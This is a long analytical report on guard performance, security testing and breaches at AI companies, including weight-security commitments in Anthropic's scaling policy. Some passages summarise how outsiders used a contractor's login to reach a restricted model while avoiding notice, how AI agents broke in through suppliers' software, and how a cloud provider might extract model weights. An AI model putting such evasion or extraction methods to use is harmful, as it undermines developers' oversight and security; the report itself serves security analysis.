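At all 30 sites, an investigator carried in a multi-tool with an illegally long blade, and nobody found it. In 25 of 26 tests, nobody confronted an investigator who sat in a waiting room drinking from a bottle labeled as vodka, even though police or guards were nearby in eight of the tests. Investigators also tried to enter nonpublic areas at 16 sites. They got in at eight, reaching offices, storage areas, treatment rooms and a lab for drawing blood. Locked doors kept them out at five. At two sites, staff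 stopped and questioned them, but only after they had entered.

These tests don't show that contract guards are better than in-house police. The guards at the federal offices were screening bags, while 28 of the 30 VA facilities had no metal detector, so the police there had little chance of finding a blade in a backpack. Of the two facilities that had a detector, one wasn't using it. At the other, the detector sounded an alarm and the staff failed to question or search the investigator, but this is a single case.

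Hospitals are also meant to be open to the public. Managers at one VA center worried that metal detectors would slow people down, and managers at another thought the detectors would make the place less welcoming. VA trains its police to seek voluntary compliance, and one of their goals with a troubled veteran is to get the person to medical staff. A data center has few visitors and doesn't need to be welcoming to strangers.

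VA police and the contract guards at federal offices were both short-staffed. VA had 19.5% of its police positions vacant in May 2025, and 58% of its facilities reported a shortage of security staff, according to Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze*. VA said it had worked to reclassify its police for higher pay and had put them under one central office. The Social Security Administration counted 510 times in three years that an office closed for hours or a full day because there weren't enough contract guards.

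The attempts to enter nonpublic areas are the most relevant to a data center, where the guards' main job is to keep people out of certain rooms. But the investigators tried doors whenever they saw an opportunity, so the results can't reliably show how often intruders would get in, even at VA hospitals. Locks seem to have been more dependable than people, since locked doors stopped the investigators at five sites and no one appears to have stopped them on the way in.

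VA's own inspections were much more favorable. By August 2025 its inspectors had accredited 132 of 139 police stations after checking training records, equipment and incident reports. Most of the facilities that GAO tested presumably belonged to accredited stations. A client that judges its guards by their paperwork could overestimate them in the same way.

### How much a few dozen tests can show

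Even if GAO had chosen its 27 tests at random, chance alone could have moved the result a long way. If guards find x items in n tests, and p = x/n, a standard way to calculate the 95% interval (Wilson's method) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 14 out of 27, this gives 0.516 ± 0.176, or about 34% to 69%. The guards' true detection rate could therefore be as low as one in three or as high as two in three. The same method gives these intervals for the other small samples:

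| Test | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contract guards find an item in a bag (GAO, 2024) | 14 of 27 (52%) | 34% to 69% |
| Contract guards find an item (FPS, reported in 2010) | 18 of 53 (34%) | 23% to 47% |
| VA staff find a blade | 0 of 30 | 0% to 11% |
| VA staff confront a drinker | 1 of 26 (4%) | 1% to 19% |
| Investigators enter a nonpublic area at a VA site | 8 of 16 (50%) | 28% to 72% |

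The intervals account only for chance. GAO chose the buildings to get a varied set and warned that the results don't generalize to other buildings. Several tests at the same building may also involve the same guards or equipment, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The missing metal detectors can explain the gap between 14 of 27 and 0 of 30, which is too large to be due to chance.

The 488 FPS tests are a larger sample, with a margin of error of only about four percentage points. Their weakness is the poor quality of FPS's records, which more tests of the same kind wouldn't fix.

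Comparing two groups of guards takes more tests than measuring one. Suppose one group detects p₁ of intruders and the other p₂, with an average of p̄. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96√[2p̄(1 − p̄)] + 0.84√[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)])² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

With rates of 50% and 70%, the top line is (1.358 + 0.571)² = 3.72. Dividing by 0.2² = 0.04 gives 93 tests per group. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

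| Detection rates to tell apart | Tests needed per group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 62 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |

GAO ran too few tests at federal offices to compare contract guards with another force, even if it had tested one under identical conditions. With 27 tests per group, a real difference between rates of 50% and 70% would be statistically significant only about one time in three.

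### Airport screening before 2001

US airports allow a fairer comparison, because passenger screening moved from private companies to the government and was later done by both. From 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated air safety and security, required airlines to screen their passengers. By 2000 the airlines used almost 100 security firms, which employed about 18,000 screeners.

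Airport screeners were paid very little, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000). Many firms started them at $6 an hour or less, and some paid the minimum wage of $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25, while a fast-food restaurant in the same building started workers at $7.

Screener turnover averaged 126% a year at 19 large airports between May 1998 and April 1999, ranging from 37% in Honolulu to 416% in St. Louis. San Francisco's rate was 110%, close to the 95% that employers there reported to Reich and colleagues before the airport raised pay. At one airport, firms trained 993 screeners over about a year and still employed 142 of them at the end.

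Screeners performed poorly in tests and seem to have got worse. In 1978 they missed 13% of the objects that FAA agents hid in carry-on bags, which both FAA and the airlines found alarming, and in 1987 they missed about 20%. FAA has kept later results secret since 1997, but *Aviation Security* (Rabkin 2004), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that detection did not improve during the 1990s. Detection fell further as the tests became more like a real attack, so harder tests may explain part of the decline.

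A change in the mix of tests can hide a decline in performance. In fiscal year 1999, screeners did worse than the year before at finding both standard objects, such as guns, and mock bombs, which are harder to spot. But FAA's combined detection rate went up because a larger share of the tests used standard objects. Suppose screeners found 80% of guns and 40% of bombs in the first year, and FAA ran 50 tests with each. The combined rate is 60%. If they found 78% of guns and 35% of bombs in the second year, but 80 of the 100 tests used guns, the combined rate rises to 69%.

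A joint test in 1998 avoided this problem. FAA and the authorities of another country, which GAO did not name, tested airport screeners in both countries with the same objects and procedures. The foreign screeners detected more than twice as many objects as the American screeners, who must therefore have found fewer than half.

The countries GAO visited commonly used security firms too, so this result does not show that government screeners perform better. Those countries differed more clearly from the United States in pay, training and who hired the firm. Canada left screening to the airlines, as the United States did, but in the other four countries the government or the airport was responsible. Foreign officials argued that airlines were under more pressure to save money, and that firms competing for their business pushed wages down. Screeners in Belgium earned $14 to $15 an hour, and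 fewer than 4% of those at its main airport left in a year. But pay in France started at about $5.80, so not every country paid much more than the United States. GAO could not determine which of the differences improved detection, and one joint test is not enough to show it.

### The federal takeover

Two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and ordered the government to take over screening at more than 440 airports within a year. Five airports kept private screeners as part of a pilot program.

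The employer was only one of several changes. Rabkin reported that new screeners needed at least 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours on the job, up from 12 and 40, followed by an average of three hours of training a week. They had to be US citizens and pass tests every year, and anyone who failed a covert test had to retrain. The workforce was also much larger, with a ceiling of 45,000 full-time positions, though that included checked-baggage screeners.

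If screeners improved after 2002, any of these changes could have been responsible. The results are secret, which makes it even harder to tell how much they improved. TSA's early covert tests found weaknesses among both federal and private screeners, so the takeover did not solve the problem.

### Private and federal screeners under the same rules

The pilot program offers better evidence about the effect of the employer, because Congress required the private screeners to meet the same hiring standards as federal screeners and get at least the same pay and benefits. Both groups followed the same procedures and took the same basic training. TSA supervised the private screeners on site and decided how many each firm could employ.

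Between September 2002 and February 2004, TSA agents ran 98 covert tests at checkpoints with private screeners and 1,066 at checkpoints with federal ones. Rabkin reported that the two groups performed similarly. If both found about half of the test objects, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten percentage points, so a modest advantage for either could have gone unnoticed. TSA also ran 245 tests with checked baggage, but only ten of them were at the private airports, too few for a useful comparison.

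A later comparison covered more airports. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) compared the 16 airports that then had private screeners with the averages for airports of similar size and type, using data from 2009 to 2011. It had four measures:

| Measure | Result at airports with private screeners |
|---|---|
| Finding fake images of weapons on X-ray screens | Above average in about half of comparisons |
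| Passing annual skills tests at the first attempt | Above average in most comparisons |
| Stopping test items in local covert tests | Details withheld |
| Giving clear instructions and following common practice at checkpoints | Below average at most of the six airports tested |

Being above average about half the time is roughly what you would expect if the employer made no difference. The other results were mixed. GAO also cautioned that checkpoint layout and the mix of passengers affect the results, so it could not attribute any difference entirely to the employer. Reports for TSA in 2004 and 2007, and one by TSA in 2008, generally found private screeners equal or better. TSA estimated in 2011 that airports with private screeners cost about 3% more to run.

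The airport evidence suggests that a contractor's employees can perform about as well as government employees when the government sets their pay, training and procedures and watches them closely. It doesn't show that ordinary contract guards would do as well. The rules left the firms little room to cut costs, which Hart and colleagues saw as the main danger of contracting, or to make improvements. One firm did promote its best screeners to supervisor instead of accepting supervisors chosen by TSA's hiring contractor. Many of the federal managers were unhappy with the supervisors they were given.

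TSA had no regular system for comparing the two groups when GAO recommended creating one. TSA had developed one by January 2014, according to GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2014).

In 2026, TSA briefly planned a program called Gold+ that would have made contractors responsible for the screening equipment as well as the screeners. This might have avoided the split in responsibility that let a broken camera go unrepaired at Y-12. NPR's *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports* (2026) reported that the president of the TSA officers' union objected that contract workers would earn less. TSA dropped the plan in August without giving a specific reason, according to Afar's *TSA's Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled*. Private screeners still work at 20 airports under the older program.

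Afar also describes a disadvantage of government employment that detection rates don't measure. During long government shutdowns, federal screeners had to work without pay, and at some airports many stopped coming. Contractors kept paying their screeners, who kept working. A legal ban on strikes, one of the main arguments for a federal force at nuclear sites, evidently doesn't guarantee that guards will come to work.

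### Do more hours of training help?

Training requirements for guards vary widely. New York requires 8 hours before an unarmed guard starts work and 16 hours of on-the-job training within 90 days. California requires 8 hours before the first shift and another 32 within six months. Some states set no minimum for unarmed guards. In 2009 GAO put the requirement for FPS contract guards at about 128 hours, including only 8 on X-ray machines and metal detectors.

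There doesn't seem to be a widely adopted training standard for data center guards. The training that Securitas advertised at Ellendale would lead to a state license designed as much for guards at shops and offices as for those at data centers. By contrast, new guards at the nuclear weapons sites trained for 9 to 16 weeks.

If more hours reliably produced better results, the best-trained groups should do best in tests. They don't:

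| Group | Initial training | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| US airport screeners before the takeover | 12 hours in class, 40 on the job | Missed 13% in 1978 and 20% in 1987 |
| FPS contract guards | About 128 hours (2009) | Missed about half |
| VA police | 7-week course, plus online training | VA staff missed 30 of 30 blades |

We can learn almost nothing about training from this ranking, however, because each group faced a different test. The airport screeners used an X-ray machine to look for standard objects such as guns, while most of the VA police had no screening equipment. The VA course also shrank from 10 weeks to 7 at the start of fiscal year 2025, but GAO ran no tests before the cut that could show whether it affected performance.

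The joint airport test is more informative because both groups looked for the same objects. Four of the five countries that GAO visited required more training than the United States. The Netherlands, for example, required screeners to qualify as general security guards, then take 40 hours of specialized training and spend two months learning on the job. But the countries also differed in pay, turnover and procedures, and it isn't public which of them took part in the test.

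What guards practice probably matters more than how long they train. An FAA study found that screeners who learned on computers detected dangerous objects more accurately than those who learned in a classroom, even though the FAA expected the computer course to take less time. To give screeners regular practice at spotting weapons, which they almost never see, the FAA also introduced a system that occasionally projects a fake one onto the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener finds out at once whether the threat was real, and the system records how often each screener notices the fakes.

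Data center guards have a similar problem, since almost everyone they meet is authorized to be there. A site could regularly send people to its doors with expired badges or forbidden devices and tell the guards afterwards how they did. An hour of this practice would probably help more than another hour on the general subjects in a licensing course, though nobody seems to have tested this at a data center.

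### What a fair test at data centers would look like

A fair comparison would give contract, in-house and government guards the same tests at similar posts. A guard at the front gate of a busy construction site has a harder job than one outside a finished computer hall, and a site with mantraps will stop more intruders than one without, whoever employs its guards. The tests should cover guards' main tasks, including refusing people who aren't on the access list, noticing an authorized person in the wrong area, finding forbidden devices and responding to alarms. Each kind of test needs its own detection rate, to avoid FAA's mistake of combining easy and hard tests.

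The test should also record how often guards stop authorized people. A guard who challenged everyone would catch every intruder, but technicians would soon pressure managers to relax the rules.

Someone other than the guards' employer should schedule the tests and grade the results. The security firm at Y-12 obtained a test in advance, and FPS recorded similar outcomes as a pass in some cases and a fail in others. The testers would need the site owner's permission and a way to stop the test safely, especially where guards are armed.

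The 93 tests per group should come from many sites, because tests at the same site tend to have similar results. If m is the number of tests at each site and ρ is the correlation between their results, the total must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten tests per site and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so each group would need about 177 tests at 18 sites. With three tests per site, each group would need about 112 tests at 38 sites.

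Few companies could make this comparison alone. CoreWeave's 49 data centers might be enough if they use different kinds of guards. Microsoft has many more, but Securitas works at so many of them that Microsoft may have too few sites with in-house guards. An industry body could pool results from several operators and publish the averages without naming the sites. That would reveal little to attackers and show outsiders whether a guard's employer affects performance.

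Companies that already have in-house guards may differ in other ways, such as by caring more about security. Randomly assigning new sites to one kind of guard or the other would be better, but few operators would agree to that. A more practical option is to test sites before and after their guards' employer changes, and to run the same tests over the same period at sites where it doesn't. Exelon's move to in-house guards at its nuclear plants could have been studied this way. The study would also have to record guards' pay, training and length of service, because these often change at the same time.

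## Known breaches at AI companies: contractors and employees

Security failures at AI companies might show more directly than those at airports or federal offices whether suppliers or employees are the bigger danger to model weights. However, none of the confirmed failures was a theft of weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identified no confirmed and publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. RAND's count of one or two leaks by 2024 doesn't contradict this, because not every leak is a theft.

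The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any weights, because a company may miss a theft or keep quiet about it. If each theft independently had a 20% chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay hidden about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). At 50%, all three would stay hidden one time in eight.

Bengio and colleagues did note other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Four incidents bear more closely on the choice between suppliers and employees:

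| Incident | Whose access | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, April 2026 | A contractor's worker | Use of the model |
| Intrusion into Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Outside researchers, through suppliers' software | Internal messages, pay records, customer contacts |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | An employee | Trade secrets about AI chips and software |
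| Recording device at OpenAI, September 2026 | An employee, allegedly | Recordings of meetings, allegedly |

### Claude Mythos and the contractor's login

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to selected partners, such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. A small group from a private channel on the chat service Discord gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, the group used the login of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. It also used information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to give feedback on AI models.

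It isn't clear who employed this member. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a worker at a third-party contractor, which would mean the person with the login worked for Anthropic through another company. Anthropic could vet a freelancer itself, but it might know very little about a contractor's employees.

The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware suggested that the group did this to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the access went beyond the contractor's environment or that anyone had compromised its own systems. Neither account explains how Anthropic found out. The group reportedly still had access when the source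 described it, so Anthropic's monitoring had probably not cut it off yet.

Nobody has reported that the group copied any weights. Users of a hosted model send it text and get text back while the weights stay on the server, so Anthropic could end the group's access by canceling a login. Unauthorized use can still be dangerous while it lasts, especially with a model that Anthropic had restricted because of what people might do with it.

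Mercor's attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. Tom's Hardware relays an allegation that LiteLLM was itself breached because of fake security credentials from another company. Anthropic may have had no contract with some of these companies, just as a developer at Ellendale would have none with Securitas.

Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, and people whose personal information leaked have filed class actions. Penalties like these might persuade a security firm to provide good guards, but Mercor faced them only after the breach became public.

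### The intrusion through business software

Anthropic pays outside researchers to find flaws in its systems. In October 2026 the startup Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic's internal systems under this program. Its researchers worked for neither Anthropic nor its suppliers and started with no special access. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, they tried for a few days without success, then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

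Cathedral's agents reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages and information on salaries and job offers. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia, relaying a Washington Post report. Anthropic said Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

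Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. There was no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with industry practice. Both have a financial interest in how serious the incident looks, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought they exposed a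 gap in how Anthropic deals with software suppliers.

Cathedral's human researchers attacked Anthropic's own software directly and failed, while its AI agents went through Anthropic's suppliers and succeeded. Because both the attacker and the target differed, these results don't show that Anthropic's software was stronger than its suppliers'. The agents might have found a way through Anthropic's software too.

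Nobody at a supplier misused a login or took a bribe, so the case is also weak evidence about suppliers' staff. It is better evidence that a company can lose control of information through products it buys, however carefully it vets people.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The department listed no model weights among them. The documents might have helped a rival build a computer for training models, but they would not have let it run Google's models.

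While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In its announcement, the Justice Department doesn't explain how Google discovered the theft. It says that Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. He therefore still worked at Google about eight months after the uploads ended, which suggests that Google hadn't noticed them or hadn't understood what they were.

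At trial, Ding's defense argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway. If the defense was right, a contractor could have taken the same files, and the case is as much evidence of how widely Google shared them as of the risk from employees.

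In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions because there wasn't enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

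On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The suggested maximum under the sentencing guidelines was six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A prison term of this length may not deter someone hoping to build a company on stolen technology.

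### The recording device at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, federal authorities arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter. He has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting conversations, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

OpenAI personnel found the recorder plugged into the back of a television on September 30, about two days after the company believes someone put it there. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, OpenAI used its own AI models to study the device and identify the engineer. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere had recorded him near the room about half a dozen times that month. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says it recorded him checking behind the television.

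The company fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A recorder is better suited to capturing ideas than to copying files, and RAND warned that people can give away ideas in a short conversation.

In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. They also said they found a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. If the prosecutors and OpenAI are both right about the dates, some of the recording began weeks before anyone put the device behind the television, and the leak went undetected for weeks even though OpenAI found the device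 soon after it was put there.

In mid-November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Days later they wrote that he had probably captured trade secrets and had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer said he had no special or covert ties to that government. On November 24 a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was no "spy story" before the court, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on January 20, though the defense plans to ask for a delay.

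### The guards' part in these cases

As far as the published accounts show, none of the four incidents depended on a guard being bribed, careless or asleep. Both breaches at Anthropic happened online, and Ding sent Google's files to his cloud account over the network. None of the accounts describes anyone getting into a data center.

Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his company, an intern used his identification card several times to make it look as if he was at Google's office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A guard who compared the intern's face with the photograph on the card could have exposed this part of the deception, but Ding had probably finished most of the copying by then.

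Physical security mattered more at OpenAI. Its security personnel opened an unattended bag and found the engineer's wallet, his identification and a second recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes the Justice Department's account. That account doesn't specify whether the security personnel worked directly for OpenAI or for a security firm. Better control of the conference room door might also have kept out an employee who had no legitimate reason to be there.

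Guards don't feature in the other cases. This seems more likely to be because the people involved had no need to get past one than because guards at AI companies are especially good.

### Why two against two settles nothing

Suppliers and employees account for two incidents each, but that count depends on how the incidents are classified. The Mythos case would count as an employee incident if a supplier's staff are insiders, which companies disagree about. The Cathedral case involved suppliers' software but not their staff. Both supplier cases happened at Anthropic and both employee cases at other companies, so any difference between the two groups could be due to differences between the companies.

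Four cases are too few to show whether supplier or employee incidents are more common. Even if they were a random sample of such incidents, the 95% interval for the suppliers' share, calculated by the same method as for the covert tests, would run from 15% to 85%. Supplier incidents could therefore be almost six times as common as employee incidents, or the reverse.

These cases are not a random sample either, because different kinds of incidents become public in different ways. Both employee cases led to criminal charges, which produce public records. The Mythos case became public because a source spoke to Bloomberg, and the Cathedral case involved a startup that had a strong incentive to advertise its success. A company that quietly fires an employee or drops a supplier may leave no public record.

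Nobody knows what share of employee or supplier incidents becomes public. If half of employee incidents did but only a fifth of supplier incidents did, two known cases of each would imply about four employee incidents and ten supplier incidents. Swapping those shares would swap the totals.

Adjusting for the number of people with access could reverse the ranking again. If the ten supplier incidents came from 5,000 people with access and the four employee incidents from 1,000, the rates would be two and four per thousand, making employees twice as risky per person. None of the companies has published the number of people with access in each group. Even total headcounts wouldn't be enough to compare the risk to weights, because most employees and suppliers' staff presumably can't reach them.

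Companies could learn more by sharing information about breaches. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states. To help a developer choose between suppliers and its own employees, the shared reports would have to include who employed the person involved and how many others had the same access.

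## Can a developer trust a data center it does not run?

A developer's most important suppliers are the cloud providers whose computers hold copies of its weights. Guards can do little to stop a provider that decides to take the weights, because they usually work for the provider or for a company further down the supply chain. If a senior manager sends a team with valid badges into a computer hall, the guards will let the team in.

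Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against this and was probably failing to do so. Two people at Anthropic replied to him: Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky, who contributed to its safety policy.

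The promise was part of that policy, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version then in force, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Under the original 2023 version, as GovAI explains, Anthropic would have had to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, so missing a security standard could, on paper, have stopped its work.

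### Habryka's argument

Habryka's case rests on four premises:

1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude, Anthropic's model, in many of their ordinary data centers, so copies of the weights are there.
3. With a senior executive's support, a team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
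4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

If all four premises are true, Anthropic was not highly protected against a group it had promised to resist. But the argument fails if any one of them is false. A reader who gave each premise an independent 80% chance of being true would give all four together only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴).

Habryka did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless. He was not sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world, and mainly wanted Anthropic's practice to match its written policy. On the day he published, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. He suspected that Microsoft's data centers were less secure than Amazon's or Google's and might let in less capable attackers as well, but said he was not confident of this.

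### What Anthropic had promised

The disputed standard is called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. It was designed for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the security part in full. Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it listed which attackers it had in mind:

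| Covered by the promise | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it |
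| State programs using broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders working for a state |

Anthropic began excluding sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the month it first applied the standard. Until then, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision to a footnote.

It is unclear from this table whether the promise covers an espionage team at Amazon. The promise covers corporate espionage teams but not sophisticated insiders, and the Amazon team would be both if a provider's staff count as insiders.

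The text mostly supports Habryka, who took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its own contractors. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees". In the changelog, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic justified the May change partly by citing the small number of employees who might be capable of theft, and did not mention anyone at a provider. A separate clause in the standard, on "third-party environments", required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the same criteria on a partner's computers.

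However, Anthropic required its partners to have protections against insider threats, so it did apply "insider" to people at other companies. Another participant in the discussion searched RAND's study of weight security and found that "insider" nearly always meant an employee, though one phrase could include others.

Anthropic may have had a better defense in its exclusion of about ten well-resourced groups. Habryka thought the exclusion didn't apply, because a provider with physical access to the machines wouldn't need an unknown software flaw. He also doubted that a list including Amazon and Google could stop at ten. But Anthropic defined these groups by their capabilities, regardless of the method they use in a particular attack. Google employs full-time researchers to look for unknown software flaws, and three companies fit easily in a list of ten. Anthropic excluded these groups on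 the grounds that a stolen model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, which is plausible for companies that already build advanced models.

### How Anthropic replied

Clinton replied that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every place it deployed its models, including cloud providers, and had made no exception for any of the deployments Habryka named. He agreed that any such exception would have been a violation. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

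Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three providers could extract the weights even with an executive's support. He accepted that, if so, Anthropic was meeting its commitment, but he remained skeptical without evidence. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed Habryka's concerns, and added comments off the record.

Clinton's two answers are compatible, because a developer can apply the same controls everywhere and still be unable to stop the company that owns the machines. But they offer very different reassurance. His first answer was about the controls, and his second implied that Anthropic had never promised to stop an attack by that company.

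Karnofsky said the policy did not cover the threat Habryka described, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He doubted that the providers have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this argument may be weaker now.

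He also defended his use of "insider", which he thought was supported by guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. People with authorized access are hard to defend against no matter who employs them, and a company has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. At that level of AI capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he didn't think theft by a provider added much to that risk. Still, he said he would push for clearer text in the next version.

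### Who counts as an insider?

The dispute over the word matters because its definition determines how many people Anthropic made no promise about. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the readers he asked had assumed 50 to 100. If each person had a one-in-10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, a group of 75 would produce an attempt about once every 133 years, and a group of 2,500 about once every four years.

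Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and he thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who did. Habryka replied that the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights. A data center executive could have that access without permission to access the weights themselves.

Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights, and that he didn't know why the footnote was worded that way. He guessed that others who could log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to copy the weights, but he wasn't confident. Later he wrote that, as he understood it, Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights. He added that the judgment wasn't his to make and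 that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

If most of a provider's staff are not sophisticated insiders, the promise covers them, and the question becomes whether Anthropic can stop them. Habryka thought it probably couldn't. He believed that even under Karnofsky's narrower definition, hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, might have both a motive and an opportunity to take the weights.

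The definition also determines which guards the promise covers. If physical access makes someone an insider, a contract guard with keys to the computer hall is a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic promised nothing about theft by such a guard. If only authorized access to weights counts, the guard is not an insider, and Anthropic was supposed to be protected even if a criminal group bribed the guard to open the door. At a place like Ellendale, the promise could therefore cover all 40 guards or exclude every guard with keys.

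Habryka's preferred fix for the policy was an explicit exception for major computing providers. Failing that, he suggested that Anthropic use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider".

### Could a provider take the weights?

Habryka's claim about where the weights are held is the least controversial part of his argument. He inferred it from the many regions in which Amazon and Google offer Claude, and from Microsoft's announcement. Anthropic (2026) confirms on its transparency page that it sells Claude through all three companies and spreads its computing across them. A provider can pass requests from one region to machines in another, so the list of regions may overstate the number of sites. But some of the provider's machines must hold the weights while the model runs.

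Habryka was less certain about the precautions at these sites, but he thought it unlikely that Anthropic could watch the cameras or see tamper-proof records of everyone who touched the machines. Even if it could, it would have trouble confirming that the cameras pointed at the right machines. A team with an executive's support could alter the access records or redirect a new copy of the model to a server of its choice.

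Several people in the discussion thought this made theft sound too easy. One pointed out that a person can stand next to a server without having access to its data. Amazon, for example, has designed its servers so that no employee can access customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of getting around such protections. He also noted that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what it would take to keep weights secret from a machine's operator, and said that most of those measures were not standard practice. The measures depend largely on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory.

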